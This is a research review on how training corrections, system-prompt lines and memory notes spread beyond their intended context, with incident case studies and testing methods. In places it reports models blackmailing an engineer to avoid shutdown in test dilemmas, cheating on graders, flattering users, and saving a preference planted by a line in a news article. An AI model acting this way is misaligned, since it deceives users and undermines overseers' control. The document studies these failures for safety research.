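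The last measure suggests that the model already has an internal feature for harmful answers in general, and that adjusting this feature is easier than building a separate rule for one domain. Something similar could hold for brevity, because a language model has seen short and long versions of almost every kind of text but has probably learned nothing about one company's channel.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely the spread follows what a model learns in training. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, each time on questions from one subject. They then compared the rate of the behaviour in that subject, *p*_in, with the rate in another, *p*_out. For each pair of subjects, most results fell close to a line

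Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and α and β are the line's intercept and slope. The same line fitted most of the models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual settings against overfitting mostly moved a model along the line, so less spread came with less learning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found the same trade-off in a test of 29 learning schedules on one model and one domain. None of them combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour elsewhere.

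The choice of which layers to train did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers of the model on unsafe medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. Training the last layers therefore let the model learn the medical behaviour well with less spread to do-it-yourself advice.

For flattery, however, *p*_out was about equal to *p*_in whichever layers were trained, so a model that flattered 60% of users who asked legal questions would flatter about 60% of those who asked about money or sport. Nobody has fitted a line relating *p*_out to *p*_in for brevity. Like flattery, brevity can go with almost any subject, so restricting which layers are trained may not contain it either.

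### Edits to a single fact

Developers can also use model editing, which changes a single fact by directly altering the model's weights. *Locality* or *specificity* is the extent to which such an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Early tests mainly covered neighbouring facts. For example, after an edit that makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, it should still place other Paris landmarks in Paris.

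Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, found side effects that these tests missed. They placed a sentence about the edited subject before an unrelated question. After a remark about the Louvre, an edited model completed a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with "Rome". They also measured changes in the whole distribution of predicted words, which revealed side effects that a check for the right answer had missed. A learned preference would fail in a similar way if it shortened an outage report only because the report mentioned the channel.

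Later methods try to build locality into the edit. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restricts a change to directions in the weights that don't affect the model's response to a chosen set of stored facts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. Earlier tests had fed models parts of the correct answer as they generated their own. The methods also broke down after about 1,000 successive edits. An edit that barely changes the model will leave unrelated answers alone, so a high locality score may only reflect a weak edit.

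A preference for brevity is harder to edit than a fact. A fact about the Louvre has a specific subject to test, but a length preference has to be tested on every kind of text the model writes.

### Tying a behaviour to its context

Tan and colleagues propose *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait. The developer removes the instruction when deploying the model. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also answered unrelated prompts in Spanish and in capitals. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

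The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The meaning of the prompt mattered, since a similarly worded prompt that did not mention faulty code gave no protection.

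Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less in general. The gap *G* in Ren's formula expresses the same idea. In the toy model, suppose an instruction about the channel limit raises the probability of a short post from 10% to 95% before training. The first step then raises each weight by 0.05 instead of 0.9, and outage reports hardly change.

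A drawback of inoculation is that the model may not write short posts when the instruction is missing. This doesn't matter if the product includes the limit with each request for the channel. But if users normally type just "write a product update", inoculation could replace overgeneralisation with undergeneralisation.

The protection is also incomplete. Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and some other system prompts easily brought out the trait. The instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, but not in Qwen2.5 7B.

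Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers. The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Tan and colleagues cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which similar prompts reduced cheating. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems with a grader it could trick. Without inoculation, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt used in the test. With inoculation, it still cheated in 23% to 45%, results varied widely between runs, and most of the improvement in correct solutions disappeared.

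Zhao and colleagues had more success with a penalty on changes under the default prompt, meaning the model's input without any added system prompt. For supervised training, the loss becomes

*L* = *L*_task + E[ *D*_KL( *f*₀(· | *s*₀, *x*) ‖ *f*(· | *s*₀, *x*) ) ],

where *f*₀ is the original model, *f* is the model in training, *s*₀ is the default prompt, and *D*_KL measures how far their answers to the same request *x* differ. Although the penalty covered only the default prompt, the goblins also retreated elsewhere. Llama's rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%.

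In reinforcement learning, a similar penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the one used for training. This is ideal when the behaviour is unwanted, but the same penalty might prevent a model from learning a correction meant for one context.

### Training that spreads too little

Anthropic's researchers have often had the opposite problem, where training generalises too little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

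The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with more of this data. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models trained on other material.

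The researchers got better results from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this material matched the result of about 85 million tokens of cases like the test, and the model also did better in an audit. The change of subject was not enough without good answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved in 19% of test cases.

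Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Results for training on documents are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories of AIs behaving well, improved behaviour in situations the documents did not describe, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a different set of documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AIs. Documents about misbehaviour affected the model's behaviour on prompts close to their contents, but the effect tended to vanish after reasoning training. Neither kind made much difference in realistic tests of chat and agent work.

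*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a learned behaviour while leaving the model's other abilities intact. A correction that has spread to every report could therefore disappear from the channel posts after the next round of training.

The contrast with emergent misalignment is partly due to how each study defines success. A few hostile answers to unrelated questions are enough to show that misalignment has spread. Safety training has to work almost everywhere, so a partial spread of good behaviour looks like a failure. The same applies to brevity. A company would notice if one report in ten left out the cause, but would hardly be satisfied if only one channel post in ten met the length limit.

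### What decides how far training spreads

How much a model learns in training explains some of the variation. Mukherjee and colleagues' results imply that a behaviour a model barely learns in one subject will barely appear in others. This fits the first attempt by Kutasov and colleagues, which had a small effect even on the tests it resembled, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which learned to pass the blackmail test and still misbehaved elsewhere.

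The training context also influences how widely a behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on programming tests), 15 system prompts and two base models. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. They then measured *narrowness*, the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. Prompts that moved the internal state further produced narrower learning, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

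To test whether distance was a cause, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer under a playful persona as it would by default. When the model then learned to cheat under that persona, the difference in cheating between the persona and other prompts dropped from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. Corrections from ordinary chats, with no distinctive system prompt, should therefore spread widely. But the experiments used explicit system prompts, and they leave open whether the result holds for contexts a model has to infer, such as an unstated channel limit.

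*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts share an underlying structure, and when the test prompts allow a coherent harmful answer. A request to "write up" something allows a short answer more easily than a form with a required field for the cause.

The reasons a model has learned for a behaviour can affect where that behaviour spreads. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on documents that set out different principles, then fine-tuned both identically, and the models ended up with different values. *Shared SFT Lessons* likewise found that training on the reason for a behaviour improved generalisation. Training data that explained the channel limit might therefore help a model apply it to similar channels but not to reports. However,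 these experiments tested whether wanted behaviour extended to new cases, not whether a reason also keeps a behaviour out of cases where it does not belong.

The same data can have opposite effects on different versions of one model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly from one copy to the next. Corrections that caused no trouble in one model could therefore make its successor write shorter reports.

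## Incident reports from deployed assistants

Incidents in real products involve conditions that experiments usually leave out, such as impatient users and several changes released at once, and these conditions make causes harder to establish. The two cases reconstructed here in most detail come from Anthropic and OpenAI. One began with a rule that developers wrote into a system prompt and the other with a reward used in training, so neither began with one user's edit. Evidence about single remarks that affected later tasks comes mostly from users' own accounts and small studies of memory.

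### A length limit in Claude Code

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, used more output tokens than its predecessor, which Anthropic said made it better at hard problems. The company tried to shorten the output through both training and Claude Code's system prompt. One new line in the prompt limited text between tool calls (the steps in which an agent runs a command or opens a file) to 25 words and final replies to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

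Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal tests and shipped the line with the new model on April 16. The company was already investigating complaints about Claude Code dating back to early March. For that investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations with *ablations*, which remove one line of the prompt at a time to measure its effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

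The exception for tasks that need more detail did not prevent the drop, possibly because its wording covered only final replies. The 25-word limit on text between tool calls had no exception, and an agent may use that text to work out what a result means before its next step. Anthropic published no separate results for the two limits, so this explanation is a guess. The exception also relied on the model to judge how much detail a task needed, and models in *PairPref* were often poor at this kind of judgement.

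Anthropic wrote the line to curb a habit of Opus 4.7, but overgeneralised by also applying it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Models can react very differently to the same kind of instruction. In *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), prompting for shorter answers cut output by 17.5% for Mistral-7B and 68.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. A limit that suits a wordy model may therefore be much too strict for another.

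Two unrelated faults had also affected Claude Code that spring.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

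These dates rule out the length limit as a cause of the complaints in March. Complaints from the four days when it was active are harder to interpret. Anthropic had fixed the other two faults by then, but people who switched to Opus 4.7 got a new model and a new prompt on the same day, so they could not tell which had caused the difference they saw.

The ablation is better evidence than the complaints because it compares the same model with and without the line. But Anthropic writes that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might do less damage in a different prompt. The company does not name the evaluation, say whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points, or say how many evaluations it ran. If it ran many, one could show such a drop by chance, although a matching drop in two models makes that less likely.

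A real drop of 3 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark would often look like noise. If a model solves 70% of the tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 3 points.

The incident is good evidence that a general length limit can damage work it was not aimed at and still pass weeks of testing. It is weaker evidence about missing detail, because Anthropic reports that coding quality fell, but not whether final replies left out information users needed.

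InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who found brevity instructions still in the prompt after their announced removal. The user wrote a script to counter five problems, including a tendency to skip re-reading source material, and reported better output. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed all five problems at once, so the result can't show which one mattered. Another user, discussing a different cause of poor output, pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with an agent directly, but in an automated pipeline it can stay hidden until several tasks later. A drop in quality could also go unnoticed in an incident report that goes straight into an archive.

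Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It has added guidance to its instruction file so that a change meant for one model applies only to that model. Changes that might make a model less capable will get a longer trial and a gradual release. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, because internal use did not at first reproduce the problems users had reported.

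### What conciseness instructions do to accuracy

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that required models to be brief found effects ranging from a loss of up to 20% to a gain of 26 percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks.

The loss of correctness seems to be small on general questions. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) tested a system prompt that asked models to write as concisely as possible. The prompt raised the average conciseness score by 12.4 percentage points and lowered correctness by 1.7 points.

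The loss was larger when a good answer had to reject something in the question. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on satirical articles and misleading posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. The shortest answer that fits the question is a country's name, but a good answer has to explain that the plan is fictional. The results of 11 models changed significantly when they were told to answer briefly, and resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20%.

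Cahyono found a similar problem with everyday advice. When the user added "Please keep it simple" to a question, 13% to 51% of answers lacked a critical item, depending on the model. Every model did worse with the request than without it.

The stored preference for short, simple answers also led models to choose for the user. Twenty of Cahyono's questions depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. The share of answers that picked an option without explaining the trade-off was at most 3% when no preference was stored, and ranged from 3% for GPT-6 Luna to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when it was. One Gemini answer recommended that a parent of two young children take the train to Edinburgh instead of flying, and gave only the reasons in favour of the train.

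*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the opposite effect. Hakim asked large models to answer maths problems in fewer than 50 words and reading comprehension questions in fewer than 10. Their accuracy rose from about 40% to 66%, apparently because long answers had given them more chances to make mistakes.

However, Hakim tested only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Large models would tend to improve on problems selected this way under almost any new prompt. That probably does not explain the whole gain, since the same selection favoured the small models and they lost only 3 points. But the experiment does not show how brevity would affect the other 92% of problems. On one reading test, BoolQ, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models. Hakim suggests that those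 questions require a model to combine information from several sentences.

These problems also had one right answer. An incident report can be entirely true and still not help engineers prevent the next outage.

Common measures of accuracy can even give shorter text a higher score. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a judge checked whether answers to 50 questions were faithful to their sources. One-sentence answers scored 0.179 higher than detailed ones because they contained fewer claims to check, and the gap reversed once the researchers controlled for length. A test that only counts unsupported statements would therefore score a three-line outage report above a full one.

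Other measures can miss the same loss. *Say Less, Mean Better* describes a method that shortened programming answers from 784 to 300 tokens, while the average quality score across all subjects fell only from 8.42 to 8.04. But the shortened answers kept less of the original content than answers simply cut off at a similar length. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) examined Caveman, a tool that makes coding agents write tersely. On seven artificial examples, Caveman reduced the text from 721 to 558 tokens without dropping any item marked as critical, but nobody measured whether agents using it completed their tasks.

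A small average loss can also hide a large loss on particular tasks. If 5% of requests need a long answer, and a length limit spoils 40% of those answers but no others, the average success rate falls by only 2 percentage points.

### OpenAI's creature metaphors

OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors under one setting, and they spread to replies without that setting. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select, whose system prompt asked for an enthusiastic mentor who used language playfully.

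OpenAI had trained its models with a reward signal for that personality. It compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and the outputs with those words received higher rewards in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The words themselves may not have caused the higher rewards, since the outputs containing them may also have been more playful in other ways. Either way, reinforcement learning makes the whole high-scoring output more likely, including words that did not affect the score.

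Replies with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy reply therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as a reply without that personality. From those figures alone, the habit would seem to have stayed mostly within the personality where OpenAI trained it.

But when OpenAI tracked mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Mentions could still be much rarer without the prompt. For example, they might triple from 3 to 9 per hundred replies with it and from 4 to 12 per ten thousand without it. At such low rates, the toy model in the previous section would produce equal proportional rises if training changed only the weights that both kinds of request share.

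OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then reinforced the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in the outputs it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from these examples to use the word even more readily.

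The fourth step could also remove the condition attached to the behaviour. The reward applied only when the input included the Nerdy prompt. If developers reused an output without that prompt, the new example would lose its context, as a memory note can, and would pair an ordinary request with a goblin metaphor. OpenAI does not say whether the reused examples kept the prompt.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often once the personality was gone, but this may be because users could no longer select the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly, not because the model had lost it.

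GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data included many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. This is the best evidence in the case that the habit no longer depended on the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it.

As a workaround, OpenAI added a line to the system prompt of Codex, its coding agent. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the line banned talk of creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. People noticed the line after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and the company published its explanation soon after.

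OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that removed every example mentioning an animal would therefore have discarded useful training data.

OpenAI does not report comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the Nerdy reward, so its explanation relies on timing and associations in the data. The goblin experiments by Zhao and colleagues support part of this explanation. They showed in small models that a habit trained under one system prompt can appear under others, but they did not test the feedback loop.

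Creature words are also unusually easy to trace, because OpenAI could search for "goblin" in its logs, rewards and fine-tuning data. If a reward for short channel posts had made an assistant leave causes out of its reports, there would be no single word to search for.

### Pooled ratings in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, completed on April 25, 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update's training included feedback from many individual users. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

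The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on user ratings. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, training favours flattery when

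2*w* > 1 − *w*, that is, when *w* > 1/3.

The main signal still prefers the honest answer, but it no longer decides the outcome.

A thumbs-up does not record why the user liked a reply. Someone who wants encouragement before a job interview may not want the same tone in a review of their business plan. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, acknowledges that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

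The incident does not show how much of the sycophancy came from ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

As with Claude Code, the tests before release had looked good. Users in a small trial liked the new model, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. It has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good.

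No single rating had a traceable effect on GPT-4o. The effect of one remark on a later task is easier to trace when an assistant stores the remark in memory.

### What users report about memory

In May 2025 the developer Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked for a picture of it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which he had not requested. When he asked why, it answered that the sign matched the setting in the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. This explanation is plausible because his request did not name the town, though a model's account of its own behaviour is not proof. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) quotes him as worrying that playful experiments like this would affect prompts for real work.

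Google warns of similar mistakes in a feature that lets its Gemini assistant use a person's photos and other personal data. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of someone with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that this person loves golf when, as MediaPost retells the example, they go there because their son does. The photos do not show the reason for the visits. Google asks users to give such answers a thumbs-down, but that rating alone does not show which inference was wrong.

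These examples do not show how often the problem occurs. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember, change or forget something. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that were phrased differently. They judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. But a grounded entry can still be too broad, as "prefers short replies" would be if the user had only asked for one post to be shortened.

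A preference in memory may not come from the user. In one of Cahyono's experiments, the user asked for a summary of a news article that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro responded by saving a preference for very short answers without warnings in every episode. They later left critical items out of 93% and 84% of their answers, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the preference.

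Some users notice that an assistant has saved memories that should have been temporary. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, watched 20 people build a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts and then interviewed them. The fourteen who had saved memories generally found them accurate, but several said that some were out of date or came from one-off conversations they did not consider meaningful. Participants liked personalisation that saved them work on the current task and disliked it when details from unrelated tasks kept coming up. Some were happy for ChatGPT to remember a coding project but not personal information.

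Thirteen participants had noticed personalised content, but nobody mentioned personalised layout or code, perhaps because there was little of it in their own sessions. But in a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the name and age in a request for a website, and GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 100 lines of styling code for younger people and 77 for older ones. Users are unlikely to notice such a difference when they see only their own version.

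*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people thought memory made answers better. In the study, 87 participants compared two answers to their own earlier ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. The study also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use those memories.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
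|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Participants liked the use of memory least when it was most eager. With the ordinary prompt, they preferred the answer with memory more often than the one without for Claude Opus 5 (48.1% against 36.5%) and GPT-5.2, but much less often for Gemini 3.1 Pro (30.7% against 59.5%). These percentages do not describe everyday use, because the researchers chose the 15 of each person's 100 queries where memory had changed the answer most. The judgements were also somewhat unstable. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

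Automatic judges chose the answer with memory substantially more often than the participants did. A company that relied on such a judge to test its memory feature could therefore overlook personalisation that its users dislike.

Interviews show more clearly what users object to. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions, eight of them specifically about memory. One user had asked for something iced to cool down, and the companion's next reply still warned against cold drinks. "He does not respect my current choice," the user said. People choose companions partly for a sense of shared history, so their expectations may differ from those of someone writing outage reports.

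Some participants also wanted assistants to carry over more. One had started a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of an unrelated task, and was annoyed when the assistant brought the problem up. But the same participant also complained about having to repeat instructions and resupply materials while generating images.

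## Testing whether a correction has spread

The most direct test of whether a correction has spread is to give an assistant the same requests with and without the correction and compare the replies. In the channel example, suppose the assistant saved the note "prefers short replies" after the user's edit. The testers run one copy of the assistant with that note and another without it. They keep the rest of the memory, the model, the system prompt and the settings the same, so any difference beyond random variation comes from the note.

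### The test on the channel example

Testers use in-scope prompts to request posts for the channel, near-scope prompts to request a long handbook article about how teams use the channel, and out-of-scope prompts to request incident reports and summaries of supply contracts. They can also write pairs of prompts that differ only in who will read the result, as in *PairPref*.

An assistant that shortens everything would pass every test in a suite made up only of channel posts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same risk with web search, where testing only whether an agent searches when it should may produce one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic therefore tested Claude both on questions that need a search, such as the weather, and on questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

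Each prompt needs a list of facts that the reply must include. Length alone is a poor measure, because a shorter reply can still be complete. For an incident report, the required facts might be the time of the outage, the number of customers affected, the cause and the remedy. The request must supply all of these facts, or the assistant might leave one out only because it didn't know it. Anthropic also suggests writing a reference answer that passes every check, to prove that the task is possible.

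The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Prompts | Median length without the note | Median length with it | Missing a required fact without the note | Missing a required fact with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel posts | 150 words | 38 words | 5% | 6% |
| Handbook articles | 900 words | 600 words | 5% | 5% |
| Incident reports | 600 words | 200 words | 5% | 10% |
| Contract summaries | 500 words | 480 words | 5% | 5% |

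The note works as intended on channel posts and hardly affects contract summaries. It has spread to handbook articles, which are a third shorter but just as complete. In incident reports, it has doubled the share of replies that lack something the reader needs.

Earlier trials in a test can affect later ones. Anthropic recommends starting every trial from a clean environment, after finding that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history of earlier trials. An assistant with a memory may also save new notes during the test, so testers should restore its memory to the same state before each request.

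*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two checks on tests of this kind. The first is to compare an unchanged model with itself. Kaplan did this 40 times on one set of questions and found an apparent difference twice, about as often as chance predicts at the 5% level. The second is to introduce a change of known strength and see whether the test detects it, since a test that misses a strong change would also miss a weaker one. For the channel example, testers could plant the line "Prefers short, simple answers", which drastically shortened replies in Cahyono's experiments.

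Test results can also depend on whether step-by-step reasoning is on. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and then asked it questions designed to reveal self-interested behaviour. With reasoning on, the model behaved much like one trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower. A memory note may not affect an assistant the way harmful training does, but the result is a good reason to test with reasoning both on and off if users can choose.

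Developers can reuse the prompts after later changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests to run automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The tests check for broken requirements, such as new factual errors, but allow the wording to differ. If an assistant has a memory, a change to how it writes or retrieves notes should also trigger the tests. How much variation to accept is less settled. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) lists the definition of a regression in such systems as an open problem.

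### Finding the cause

Often a team notices short incident reports before it knows which correction caused them. It can then repeat one failing request and change one thing at a time:

1. Start a new conversation. If full reports return, the cause was probably in the earlier turns. The assistant must not be able to consult past chats.
2. Turn memory off. If this restores the reports, a saved note is the likely cause.
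3. Remove the product's system prompt and any instruction files, for example by calling the model directly through the developer's API.
4. Run the previous version of the model with the same prompt and memory. If only the new version writes short reports, the cause probably lies in its training.

If a step points to the memory or the system prompt, the team can remove its lines one by one. In an arithmetic puzzle from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the researchers removed each of three parts of the prompt in turn and sampled five answers each time. Removing the request to convert units changed all five answers. Removing an instruction to report a smaller number than the correct one changed none, because the model had not been following it. A suspicious line in a prompt therefore may not have caused the problem. Five samples are enough to reveal an effect as large as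 the first, but if removing a line changes 45% of answers, five samples will still show no change about one time in twenty.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a removal test isolates a component only if everything else stays fixed, including the tasks and the scoring. It also recommends comparing at least three versions when testing a memory. For the channel note, a useful third version would replace "prefers short replies" with an unrelated note of similar length. If reports become shorter with that note too, the content of the original note is not the cause.

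If memory contains both "prefers short replies" and "values brevity", removing either one may change nothing because the other remains. The team can catch this by also testing each note alone in an otherwise empty memory. With many notes, a quicker method is to remove half of them at once and keep searching within the half whose removal restores the full reports. For 20 notes this takes about five rounds, if only one note is responsible.

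Records of real use can narrow the search before any of these experiments. The team can compare report lengths between users with and without the note, between task types, and before and after each release. OpenAI used a comparison like this to help trace its models' mentions of goblins to one personality. Combining all the data can hide the pattern. Anthropic found that three faults in Claude Code had affected different parts of its traffic at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Comparisons between users can also mislead, because people whose memory contains a brevity note may want shorter reports. Comparing responses to the same requests with and without the note gives stronger evidence.

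### How many prompts the test needs

The rise from 5% to 10% in the table could be chance if the testers ran only a few reports. Suppose they give different prompts to the two versions of the assistant, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true rates of incomplete reports. The number of prompts needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

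The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, which is called its *power*. For a rise from 5% to 10%, *n* is about 430, or 435 with a common variant of the formula. For a fall in task success from 60% to 57%, it is about 4,200. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

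A small test suite can easily miss such changes. With 50 incident reports for each version, the chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% is about 16%. For the fall from 60% to 57%, it is about 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. A rise from 5% would have to reach about 24% to be detected reliably.

Anthropic calls 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a great start, because changes early in development tend to have large effects. It adds that more mature products may need larger tests. A 50-task test would detect a note that makes an assistant omit the cause from most reports, but probably not one that makes it do so in one more report in every twenty.

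Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number needed. Some outages are harder to describe than others, and a paired comparison removes much of that variation. In the formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the expression in square brackets becomes

*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ − 2ρ√(*p*₁*q*₁*p*₂*q*₂),

where *q* is 1 − *p* and ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the rise from 5% to 10% needs about 230 prompts and the fall from 60% to 57% about 2,100. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15.

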